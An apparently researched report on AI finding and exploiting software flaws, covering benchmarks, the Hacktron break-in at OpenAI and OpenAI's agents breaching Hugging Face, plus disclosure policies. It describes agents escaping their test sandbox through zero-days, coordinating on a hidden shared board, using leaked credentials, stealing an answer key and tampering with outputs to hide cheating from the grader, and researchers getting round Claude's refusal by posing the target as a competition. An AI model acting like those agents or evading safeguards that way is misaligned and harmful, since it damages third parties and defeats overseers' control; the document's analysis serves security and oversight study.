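Progress in finding unknown flaws is harder to see. An internal Anthropic test gives a model an up-to-date open-source program and an entry point for input, but no hint about where a flaw might be. The test covers roughly 830 entry points in 228 projects. The model scores 0.2 for a memory crash and more for each step towards taking control, up to 1.0.

Mythos 5.1 reached the top score on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on 4. But the three models found something in almost the same share of attempts, at 78.7%, 80.0% and 79.4% respectively. In this test, Mythos 5.1 was better at exploiting flaws but no better at finding them. One possible reason is that 79% is close to the ceiling, because Anthropic chose entry points for which crashing inputs were already known. That choice also means 79% isn't the success rate to expect from arbitrary software.

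Another possibility is that models differ less in spotting flaws than in exploiting them. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a writer with a background in penetration testing, considers a paper from the firm AISLE Security in which cheaper models identified the same flaws as Mythos. That result is weaker evidence if the cheaper models had less code to search, because a flaw is easier to recognise once someone has narrowed down where to look. The essay also discusses cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, in which Mythos found only one flaw, of low severity. Firefox and the security company Palo Alto Networks reported the opposite pattern. The cURL result could mean that Mythos missed flaws or that the code had few left.

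OpenAI's work with Trail of Bits is better evidence of what AI can find in practice. By June 2026 the firm's engineers had used GPT-5.5-Cyber and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, on 19 open-source projects. They had identified hundreds of security issues, and the projects had already merged dozens of patches. One of their most productive methods, which resembled Big Sleep's, was to build a system that reads the public record of old flaws, works out the pattern behind each one and searches other code for it.

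AI also helped prepare for the search. The engineers had it build a complete set of fuzzing tools, with dozens of entry points, in less than a day. They estimate that this would ordinarily take a person at least several weeks. AI complemented fuzzing here, since much of its value lay in setting up fuzzers that nobody had found the time to build.

OpenAI reports other discoveries from the same period:

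- In the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5-Cyber flagged hundreds of issues and automatically produced 24 exploits that give an ordinary user greater privileges.
- In the operating system OpenBSD, which is known for its attention to security, OpenAI's models found a flaw that was 23 years old.
- In Chrome's V8, OpenAI's researchers reported five exploitable flaws, and the developers fixed three of them within days of introducing them.

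GPT-5.5 found a Firefox flaw during a safety evaluation, and Mozilla patched it two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin. According to OpenAI, five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew because of the patch. If those teams had planned to use the same flaw, GPT-5.5 had found one that skilled humans considered good enough for a major competition.

OpenAI says that its models produce a high volume of false positives but gives no number, so readers can't tell how many wrong reports the engineers read for each real flaw. Trail of Bits reviewed every finding by hand before sending it to a maintainer. Hundreds of confirmed issues in 19 projects is an impressive result for a team of specialists using AI, but a maintainer with the same AI and an hour to spare might not do as well.

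### Results without expert guidance

A sceptic could say that the experts deserve most of the credit. OpenAI acknowledges that in this kind of research people normally point the agent at a part of the software they know well, suggest ideas and stop it from pursuing dead ends. The AI Cyber Challenge banned such help during the contest, but each team had spent up to two years building into its system what it knew about finding flaws.

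OpenAI tested the objection more directly with Astra. It chose a browser and an operating-system kernel, both widely used and well defended. Its security experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra received a goal, the source code, working copies of the software and common research tools. It could also use the web and run up to 64 subordinate agents.

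In the browser, Astra found several unknown flaws and combined them into an exploit that escaped the sandbox. This took 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the released version, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra found several unknown flaws and within 12 hours had used one to gain full privileges from an ordinary account.

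These results do not fit well with the idea that experts do most of the work, although people still chose the targets, prepared the equipment and caught the mistake about the browser's defences. Two targets are too few to show how often such attempts succeed, and OpenAI did not publish what the runs cost.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides a broader sample. Irregular, a security laboratory that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI on this evaluation. Its FrontierCyber test sets goals on current software and devices without planting any flaws. A model may need to find a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic set-up. Astra achieved 86 of the 226 goals and GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in a widely used database, a browser's JavaScript engine and a mobile phone.

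Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model achieved any of the seven goals in the hardest category. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's browser result, but the difference may come from the choice of targets, or from the time and number of agents that OpenAI allowed. In Irregular's browser case, the content sandbox was switched off, so a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape it. Until someone repeats OpenAI's experiment on more targets, it is safer to say that Astra can break some hardened systems without guidance than that it usually can.

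Some human help makes little difference. In one version of ExploitBench, the testing software prompted Mythos 5.1 to keep trying whenever it stopped early. This raised the average number of milestones it reached from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16. The prompt contained no expertise, so the gain came from persistence alone.

### The software that AI platforms run on

AI companies depend on a lot of software that resembles the targets in these tests. Their agents run code, open many kinds of files and send requests through servers that restrict where traffic can go. OpenAI built an internal test, Sandbox Bench, with 22 challenges based on programs like those in its own systems. The model receives the source code for each.

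Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. Astra broke four of the five runtimes (programs that execute other code), five of the 14 parsers (programs that interpret files) and one of the three proxies that control outgoing traffic. All but one of the flaws are zero-days, so the model is unlikely to have learned about them in training.

Success in this test would not by itself let a model escape OpenAI's systems. OpenAI says it does not rely on these programs for security, because they run inside containers and hardened virtual machines. But such layers can fail together. During the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's models escaped partly through a zero-day in a package proxy. OpenAI has not named the programs in Sandbox Bench while their developers work on patches, so outsiders cannot yet judge how widely other AI companies use them.

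Dong and colleagues' agents found flaws in AI infrastructure by searching for variants of known flaws, a method that also worked well for Trail of Bits. That firm's 19 projects included Python, the language used to write much machine-learning software, and aiohttp, a Python library for web clients and servers. A flaw in either could affect many AI platforms, but OpenAI has not said how many of the issues were in those two projects.

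### From open source to closed platforms

Much of an AI platform's source code is closed to outsiders, usually including the code that handles accounts, billing and conversations. How far the results from open-source software carry over to this closed code depends on what the agent can examine instead of the source.

For desktop programs and phone apps, the agent can try to work backwards from the compiled program. SRE-Bench tests this ability with 262 compiled programs derived from 19 private projects, which the models could not have seen in training. Astra fully solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The results suggest that missing source code is no longer much of an obstacle to understanding a program, which is the first step in finding its flaws. The challenges do not test the flaw-finding itself.

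Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes a test on the closed-source Windows kernel. Researchers gave Mythos recent public patches, and it crashed the system using 18 of the 21 flaws the patches fixed. It also produced eight distinct exploits, the first within 31 minutes. Because the patches showed the model where to look, it was exploiting known flaws (n-days) rather than discovering new ones.

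Irregular's phone test also involved discovering a flaw. Astra reverse-engineered parts of a modern phone's software and found that an app with permission to read text messages could also alter or delete them. The flaw let an app exceed its permissions rather than causing a crash, and nobody had planted it. Astra could confirm it because the phone has separate permissions for reading and writing, so it was clear that an app with only read permission should not be able to change messages. Astra practised on its own data before changing the test's target message.

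Flaws in a hosted service are harder to find because the code never leaves the company. The agent can send requests and study the replies, but it can't attach a debugger or see why a request failed. It also can't reset the service, as agents could at any time with their targets in ExploitGym, and each attempt may leave a record that the company's security staff can read. An agent that is very good at breaking in may still be easy to notice. In Irregular's tests, Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but its average success rate on evasion was 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

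Some flaws in hosted services are nonetheless easy to confirm from outside. For example, one customer should never be able to read another's data, however the service is coded. A tester with two accounts can put a known record in one and check whether the other can read it. Uzonyi had no such record to check against.

Developers' safeguards make the public versions of these models less useful for such work. Anthropic lets users of Claude Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code but blocks the same work on compiled programs, which it considers more typical of attackers. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked the agent before its first action in 88.2% of the ExploitGym tasks, and the agent made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. Nearly all the capabilities measured in these tests came from models with such safeguards reduced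 or removed. The companies that build leading models, and the researchers they trust with fuller access, are therefore best placed to use one to look for flaws in a rival's closed platform.

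## Cases of AI finding flaws in another AI company's systems

In July 2026, AI played a part in break-ins at two AI companies. While taking a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Less than two weeks later, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to get into OpenAI employees' accounts.

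| | Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI | The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target | The three researchers | The agents |
| Who found the flaws | Claude helped find one in the forum's software; the researchers found one in OpenAI's login system | The agents |
| Cost of the AI | Under $3,000, spread over attacks on several companies | No figure in OpenAI's technical report |
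| How the victim found out | The researchers reported it | Its own monitoring |
| Who told the public | Hacktron | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

### Hacktron's way into OpenAI

Hacktron is a small firm in India, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Its researchers Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini began looking for flaws at leading AI companies a few months before publishing their results, according to Bradbury's *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (2026). They examined OpenAI's public help forum, among other systems.

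The forum runs on Discourse, which many organisations use for discussion sites, and people can log in with their OpenAI accounts. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, the researchers suspected that anyone who controlled the forum could use that login to reach other OpenAI services. To test this, they first had to take over the forum.

On 23 July they began studying how Discourse handled uploaded pictures. It passes some picture formats to libheif, an open-source library with a flaw that let an attacker take control of the server using a specially made picture. Claude Opus 4.8 had helped them find the flaw but couldn't produce a reliable exploit for it. *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) describes several failed sessions in which Opus 4.8's exploit worked only with a standard memory defence switched off.

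Anthropic released Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July. The researchers gave it the same problem in a new session, and it produced a working exploit in about three hours. That exploit was for a different kind of processor, so they had to adapt it to the forum's set-up. By the next morning it worked on their own copy of Discourse, and they then used it on OpenAI's.

Once the researchers controlled the forum, they could exploit a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on, the system that lets people use one account for several services. This let them get into the accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, both for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Several of these people were OpenAI employees, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026). The forum held none of OpenAI's code, but one employee had connected Codex to the company's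 private code on GitHub.

In their own account, *Hacking OpenAI*, the researchers rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) confirm that they compromised several employees' accounts on 25 July and could then reach internal repositories, and potentially many other connected services. To prove this without learning anything sensitive, they had an OpenAI agent, an employee's Codex, carry out the last step of the break-in by proposing a harmless change in the company's main internal repository.

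Outsiders cannot look up a proposed change in a private repository, but OpenAI fixed its side of the problem about 14 hours after Hacktron's report and later paid the researchers for it, which is good evidence that the access was real.

### The 72 hours, the $3,000 and the $6,500

Headlines such as *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* (Collins, 2026) gave the time as under 72 hours. That figure is accurate for the period from 23 July, when the researchers began studying the forum's picture uploads, to 25 July, when they reached the repository. It excludes the earlier work on AI companies and the experience that led three specialists to suspect the login system.

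Trent reports that Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on model use for a campaign against software that reads the same family of image formats. The campaign also covered Slack, Meta, GitHub Enterprise and others, so the OpenAI part must have cost less. But the figure excludes labour, and three specialists' time over three days would probably have cost more than the tokens did.

OpenAI paid $6,500 for only the weakness in its own login system, because the forum was outside the scope of its bounty programme. The $3,000 was for something else, so the $3,500 difference is not Hacktron's profit on the break-in.

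The bounty also does not show what the access was worth. OpenAI paid $6,500 for a route into its internal code, about a quarter of the $25,000 it had offered for a GPT-5 jailbreak. Trent cites the commentator Theo Jaffee, who argued that someone who wanted to copy the repository would have paid vastly more. Nobody has tested that claim, but it is hard to believe that a criminal buyer would have offered less than OpenAI paid.

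### What Claude did and what the people did

Trent argues that Claude deserves much less credit than it got in the headlines. Claude wrote the exploit for libheif, but the researchers picked the company, worked out how images passed through the forum's software and built the environment where Claude could test its exploits. They also found the login weakness, decided not to read OpenAI's source code and wrote the report.

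Claude refused to write exploits against live remote systems, so the researchers got round its safeguards by making the target look like part of a hacking competition. Anthropic's only known part in the affair was releasing the model.

The exploit mattered more than Trent's division of labour suggests, though he is right that Claude did not decide to attack OpenAI. With Opus 4.8, the researchers had a target, a flaw and a theory about the login system but could not get in. Opus 5 solved that problem overnight. Only a small number of specialists can reliably corrupt a program's memory, and Trent himself thinks that weeks of this work are shrinking to hours.

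This case is also a rough experiment, because the same people gave the same problem to two versions of Claude and only the newer one, Opus 5, solved it. However, they understood the problem better by the second attempt, and one success does not show how often Opus 5 would succeed. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Anthropic and OpenAI measured large improvements on exploitation benchmarks in 2026.

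### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, without being asked to, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes it as about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

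Both qualities contributed to what happened. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those may be impossible. Most people would give up on such a task, but these agents rarely did. They were more likely to look for a way round a task the harder it was and the longer they worked on it.

Agents working on separate tasks also got help from each other. They were not supposed to have any contact, but they discovered that they could leave notes on a shared server from which they downloaded software packages. In one of the earliest notes, on 12 May, an agent asked others to upload a missing file it needed if they found it. By July the agents were using the notes to share tools and files, message one another and settle conflicts over who was doing what. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

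The agents left their test environment through previously unknown flaws in that package server. After reaching the internet, agents in several test runs inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers, a sensible guess because developers keep many AI benchmarks there.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that needed impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led other agents astray, but agents had gone to Hugging Face before. On 13 May, an agent in a different training run thought its exercise might have come from the site and searched there for a file, using another person's publicly exposed access token. On 26 May, agents found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository. OpenAI has found no evidence that these events were connected to July's break-in. If they were separate, the choice of Hugging Face looks more like a tendency of these models than one agent's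 strange idea.

### What the agents reached

On 10 July, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. It checked that the credentials still worked and shared them with the other agents. The next day, agents used accounts like these to upload datasets designed to exploit weaknesses in how Hugging Face's servers processed them. Willison quotes Hugging Face's first notice, which attributed the initial access to a malicious dataset.

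From there the agents moved quickly. It took them less than 13 hours to get from running code in one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level control in several. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Bloomberg reported that a skilled human would have needed weeks. By 13 July, as OpenAI reports, the agents had

- run code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets;
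- gained full control of at least one underlying machine;
- taken production credentials, including ones for Hugging Face's private network and its staff messaging system;
- downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

Hugging Face's investigators counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, an average of about five a minute, according to The Decoder. The count is a good measure of the agents' activity but not of their skill, since an action might be a clever exploit or one of many failed requests. The 41 servers are a better guide to how far the agents got.

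*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the models read ExploitGym's answer key. OpenAI adds that they copied two private files, of 16 and 731 megabytes, belonging to CyberGym, a related benchmark.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a much smaller role. One of its agents repeated an exploit that had already worked for others, ran code on another server and tried to get further, but Hugging Face's access controls stopped it. Another used a shared credential to read ten protected rows of a dataset. But OpenAI also sold this model to customers, though with safeguards that were missing during the test.

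OpenAI says on its page about the incident that the agents also used four accounts on four other companies' services, after finding the credentials on the internet. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two. The agents also broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone, although Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

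On 13 July the agents did something very like Hacktron's proof when they changed one of Hugging Face's private repositories and opened a draft proposal for the change, which nobody merged. Hacktron's researchers stopped once they had shown that they could make such a proposal, but the agents, which had already downloaded private repositories, used theirs to run code inside Hugging Face's systems.

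### How each company noticed

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion. The company announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and despite some hosted AI models refusing to analyse the attack logs.

OpenAI had more opportunities to notice, and earlier ones. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents probing its internal network, and staff traced the activity to the improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the package server, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

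Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company did not realise its models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face announced the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Even then, OpenAI did not immediately connect the attack to its models. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The connection emerged from a separate alert. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity in its research systems, where agents were by then gaining control of more machines. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They warned Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had been investigating the same intruder and had also come across the name of OpenAI's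 package server.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the models were often explicit about cheating in their reasoning, but OpenAI built or extended much of this monitoring after it knew what to look for. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. On 27 June they had an alert, a correct explanation of it and the power to stop the test.

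In the Hacktron case, OpenAI learned of the break-in from the people who had carried it out. Trent reports that, according to Hacktron, only Shopify noticed the wider campaign, which involved thousands of malformed pictures and crashing programs. The break-in happened on 25 July, the day OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's security staff were presumably on high alert that week, which makes their failure to notice the break-in more striking.

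### Which weaknesses were zero-days

Neither break-in relied on zero-days alone.

| Weakness | Type | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw in libheif | N-day | Claude Opus 4.8 with the researchers, although it was already public |
| OpenAI's single sign-on | Zero-day in how OpenAI had set up its login | The researchers |
| The package server that OpenAI ran | Zero-days | The agents |
| Hugging Face's processing of datasets | Probably zero-days | The agents |
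| User credentials for Hugging Face and other services | Exposed credentials | The agents, in public places |
| Settings inside Hugging Face's systems | Weak configuration | The agents |
| The Linux kernel on OpenAI's own servers | N-day | Already public; the agents adapted an existing exploit |

Cornelißen compared Hacktron's account with the official advisories and found that the libheif flaw had been public, with a fix, since 19 May. This is the flaw most likely to be mistaken for a zero-day found by AI, because Bradbury writes that the researchers used Opus 4.8 to discover it. If Claude worked it out from the code, it rediscovered a known flaw.

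This n-day was almost as hard for OpenAI to guard against as a zero-day, though. The forum's software came packaged with the operating system Debian, whose current versions still contained the old libheif in July, so an administrator who had installed every Debian update would still have been exposed. Trent adds that libheif's developers had not originally marked the fix as a security patch, so Debian had less reason to hurry.

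The true zero-day in the Hacktron case was therefore the login weakness, and people found it. rootxharsh and colleagues describe it as a misconfiguration, but it still counts as a vulnerability because it let a stranger into employees' accounts. OpenAI did not know about it. Because the weakness existed only on OpenAI's side, it would generally not get a CVE, so the CVE catalogue would include the old flaw in libheif but not the new one at OpenAI.

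AI agents found zero-days in Hugging Face's platform if the company did not already know about the weaknesses in its dataset processing. OpenAI says the agents discovered vulnerabilities there, and nothing suggests that Hugging Face knew of them. I would still call them only probable zero-days, because some features for loading datasets run code by design, and a company may know about that risk without having found a safe way to limit it.

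Exposed credentials are a different problem from software flaws. The owner of a leaked password has to replace it, because patching the software that accepts it doesn't help. A company could remove every vulnerability from its code and still be attacked by an agent that searches the internet for its users' passwords. In May, OpenAI's agents had already used exposed credentials to create a Hugging Face repository without exploiting any flaw in Hugging Face.

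The zero-days in the package server were nonetheless essential to July's break-in, because the agents would have had much more difficulty getting out without them. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) contrasts the break-in with the breaches in tests run by Irregular, where Anthropic's models already had internet access by mistake. OpenAI's case is more informative about how capable the models are, but the configuration mistakes probably matter just as much for preventing the next incident.

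### What each case proves

The Hacktron case shows that a few skilled people with a commercially available model can get into a leading AI company's internal systems in days. It does not show that AI can find a zero-day in such a company, because people did that part. It is also weak evidence of what an amateur could do. An amateur with Opus 5 might have obtained the exploit if Claude had not refused, but might never have thought to try a help forum as a route to OpenAI's source code.

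The Hugging Face case is much stronger evidence of what AI can do without a person directing it. Agents chose the target, found the flaws, wrote the exploits and decided what to do next. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called it "mind-blowing" that all of this had happened autonomously, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). People still supplied the task, the computing power and a lot of time, and they let the test continue after the first warnings.

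It is less clear how the result applies to the models that customers use. OpenAI had deliberately removed the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, along with the usual instructions and the system that reviews an agent's riskier actions, so that it could test what the models can do without them refusing. When OpenAI later restored the instructions and software that accompany its products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in preliminary experiments. OpenAI also found that its reviewing system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked.

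A hundredfold reduction is large, but OpenAI did not say how often the behaviour occurred before it. If the agents originally broke out in one run in ten, they would still do so in one in a thousand. That rate might be acceptable in a small test but worrying in a product that people run millions of times. The safeguards also leave the underlying ability intact. Anyone who obtained or trained a similar model without them could deliberately use the same skills against a target.

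OpenAI writes that the incident shows agents can defeat "hardened production environments". Hugging Face's defences did stop some of the agents' attempts. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* attributes part of the agents' progress to ordinary misconfigurations, and the agents began with credentials that users had leaked. The incident is therefore better evidence that agents can break into a typical technology company than into a very well defended one. The same caution applies to Hacktron's success against OpenAI, which depended on a forum that shared a login with much more sensitive systems.

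Most of what is publicly known about the Hugging Face break-in comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research models. But its account includes a good deal that reflects badly on the company, such as the alert of 27 June and the decision to resume testing. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, to assess how the models behaved. Hugging Face's investigation also supports the central facts.

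Hacktron also has commercial interests, since it sells AI security tools and an impressive break-in is good advertising. In a notice on its website, above Pedhapati's *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face*, it announces that OpenAI is partnering with it to find vulnerabilities. OpenAI's fix and payment make it unlikely that Hacktron invented anything important, but the evidence for the claims about cost and about which companies failed to notice is mainly Hacktron's own account.

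### Who told the public

People made all the announcements in both cases. Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, three days after the last of the main intrusions. On 21 July OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. Two of its researchers gave more details at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, as Axios reported. OpenAI released its technical report on 26 August. Meanwhile, OpenAI had privately reported the package server's flaws to the company that makes the software.

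Hacktron also reported its findings privately before publishing them. Its public account is dated 13 September, 50 days after the break-in and long after OpenAI had fixed the login weakness. Most press coverage began on 18 September. Claude had no part in deciding whether or when to publish.

OpenAI's agents shared flaws with one another by posting working techniques and stolen credentials on their message board, and agents in other runs used them. This made a flaw that one agent had found available to many, as publication would, but it was not publication because nobody outside OpenAI was meant to see the board.

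The agents stored some stolen data and the results of some attacks in public Hugging Face datasets, and sent other results through text-sharing websites. A stranger who found the right dataset might have worked out that something was wrong with Hugging Face's servers. But the agents were using these places to store data and pass it between machines. They encrypted one of the stolen archives and split it into five parts before uploading it, which suggests they didn't want people to read it.

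The agents had little to gain from announcing a flaw, because they needed it to stay open until they had the answers. OpenAI found that the models sometimes tampered with their own outputs to hide the cheating from the automated grader. An AI that finds a flaw while pursuing another goal will often have a reason not to publicise it, because someone would probably then fix it.

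## What it means for an AI to publicise a flaw

People made every announcement in the Hacktron and Hugging Face cases, but AI already does some of the work that leads to publication. Google's Big Sleep agent wrote a nearly finished report on the SQLite flaw in 2024. Claude rates the severity of the flaws it finds, and one of Anthropic's services sends findings to maintainers before any person checks them. The leading AI companies still let people decide whether to publish, although in November 2026 Google's Project Zero adopted a rule that a computer could carry out.

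### From silence to full disclosure

Suppose an agent finds a second flaw in Lantern, the imaginary program for running language models. The agent's operator can keep silent, which leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. Silence isn't always deliberate. Anthropic and its partners, for example, have confirmed many flaws that they haven't yet had the capacity to report.

The operator can also report the flaw privately to Lantern's maintainers and leave the rest to them. In coordinated disclosure, the operator reports privately but also plans to publish, either after a patch or at an agreed deadline. In full disclosure, the operator publishes the details without waiting for a patch. The details can also become public by accident, for example if the agent files its report on a public bug tracker.

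Coordinated disclosure becomes full disclosure if the deadline passes without a patch. By July 2025 this had happened with 95 of 2,131 flaws, according to Project Zero's regularly updated policy FAQ (2019). An open-source project can also expose a privately reported flaw by releasing the fix. Project Zero considers a public change to the source code usually equivalent to disclosure, even if it is not labelled as a security fix.

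AI can cause different problems depending on whether it writes the report, sends it or decides what becomes public.

| | AI drafts the report | AI sends the report | AI decides whether to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | An unsent draft may leak | Does not apply | The AI may keep the flaw from its own operator too |
| Private report | The report may be convincing but wrong | Maintainers may get hundreds at once | The AI may end a secrecy that the maintainers were relying on |
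| Coordinated disclosure | A wrong severity rating may set the wrong deadline | The deadline may start although the report went to a dead address | The AI has to judge whether a patch works or a delay is reasonable |
| Full disclosure | The draft may include a working exploit that defenders don't need | Nobody has a chance to stop it | No accountable person has weighed the harm |
| Accidental exposure | The draft may contain passwords or private data | A private report may go to a public page | The AI may not recognise that it is publishing anything |

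### Severity ratings and unchecked reports

There is good data on one part of drafting, the severity rating. Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of outside security firms for 1,868 flaws, and they matched exactly in 88.0% of cases. Agreement was much lower for the flaws Claude rated critical, where the firms agreed on only 170 of 302.

Most of those disagreements would not affect when Anthropic publishes. From January 2027, it will give critical and high-severity flaws the same 30-day deadline and all others 45 days, and the firms rated 110 of the disputed flaws as high. If Claude's rating replaced the firm's, 95 of the 1,868 flaws, about 5%, would get a different deadline. The true rate of disagreement could be higher if the firms saw Claude's ratings before giving their own. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer's rating, since maintainers know best how people use their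 software.

AI already sends some reports with little human involvement. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* requires a clear label on reports of flaws that AI discovered, and states that a human researcher has "generally" reviewed and confirmed each finding the company reports. But of the 5,087 reports Anthropic had sent by 2 November 2026, 3,225 went to maintainers without a check by outside firms, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

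Through Anthropic's OSS Scanner, maintainers of important open-source projects can apply to have Anthropic's models scan their code periodically and send them findings that no human has reviewed. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) exempts these findings from the new disclosure deadlines. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that Anthropic did not say which deadline does apply. It is reasonable not to set a publication deadline for an unconfirmed finding, but if a maintainer ignores one that is correct, it's unclear when anyone else will hear about it.

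### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Project Zero decide when to publish

The three organisations differ mainly in how much they leave to judgement. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) sets out Project Zero's current rule, which fixes the publication date whether or not the vendor has released a patch. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no date. Anthropic's policy has deadlines but allows extensions.

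| | OpenAI | Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks what an AI finds | A security engineer | Generally a human security researcher | No separate rule for AI |
| Normal deadline | None | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Extra time | As long as OpenAI agrees to | 14 days on request, if the maintainer is making progress | None, except in rare cases |
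| Attackers already using the flaw | OpenAI may publish | 7 days, with 7 more possible | 7 days, under Google's general policy |
| Vendor releases a patch | OpenAI usually asks permission to publish | Full technical details about 30 days later | No change, unless the vendor asks for earlier publication |
| Vendor does not answer | OpenAI may publish or tell an outside body | An outside coordinator after 15 days, then publication at the deadline | Publication at the deadline |

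For reports sent before 2027, Anthropic allows 90 days regardless of severity. It waits 30 days before contacting an outside coordinator, and 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

Suppose Anthropic, Project Zero and OpenAI each report the same serious flaw in Lantern on 1 March 2027. If the maintainers never answer, Anthropic would turn to a coordinator around 16 March and publish on 31 March. Project Zero would publish on 30 April, and OpenAI could publish at any time or never. If the maintainers release a patch on 21 March, Anthropic could announce the flaw then but would normally withhold full details until 20 April. Project Zero would still publish on 30 April, and OpenAI would usually wait for the maintainers' consent.

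Project Zero adopted its rule partly because AI has increased its workload. Silvanovich writes that the team now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one. It will still track whether a vendor has fixed a flaw, but publication no longer depends on a fix.

The new rule rewards fast patching. Under Project Zero's previous *90+30 policy*, the team published a flaw 30 days after a patch if the vendor met the 90-day deadline. A flaw patched on day 47 became public on day 77, and one patched on day 83 became public on day 113. Both would now become public on day 90, which gives the faster vendor's users 43 days to install the patch and the slower vendor's users seven. Silvanovich, however, thinks a quiet period after a patch is worth little now that attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the patch.

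OpenAI and Anthropic have responded in opposite ways to AI finding more flaws. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says that its models will probably find more flaws, and more complex ones, so maintainers might need more time. Anthropic shortened its deadlines 17 months later because AI can help write fixes and because different models increasingly find the same flaws, though it gave no figure for how often they do. Both companies describe real effects, and which matter more probably depends on how many people a project has to handle reports.

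OpenAI's approach is flexible, but maintainers will find it hard to predict. OpenAI normally keeps a flaw private until the vendor agrees to publication. But it may publish without consent if

- there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw;
- contacting the vendor may be futile;
- the vendor is unlikely to act, or has not acted diligently;
- publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users, other people or the public interest;
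- the law requires it.

The policy also lets OpenAI deviate from its rules. A maintainer who spends four months on a difficult patch cannot tell from these exceptions whether OpenAI would consider that diligent work.

Anthropic's deadlines aren't completely predictable. In November 2026 it was still holding some serious reports past its 90-day deadline, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. It also makes allowances for software that is hard to update and for mistakes that recur across many projects. When a mistake recurs, it aims to warn every affected maintainer before publishing. This second allowance could matter a lot for AI infrastructure, where Dong and colleagues found recurring mistakes.

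A fixed rule makes it harder for a company to favour itself. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six flaws that had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

### Permission to look for flaws

Searching a rival's platform for flaws may itself be illegal or break the rival's terms. Anthropic's policy covers closed-source software only where the company has "appropriate authorization" for security research. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the closed-source zero-days the model found as coming from authorised programmes or arrangements.

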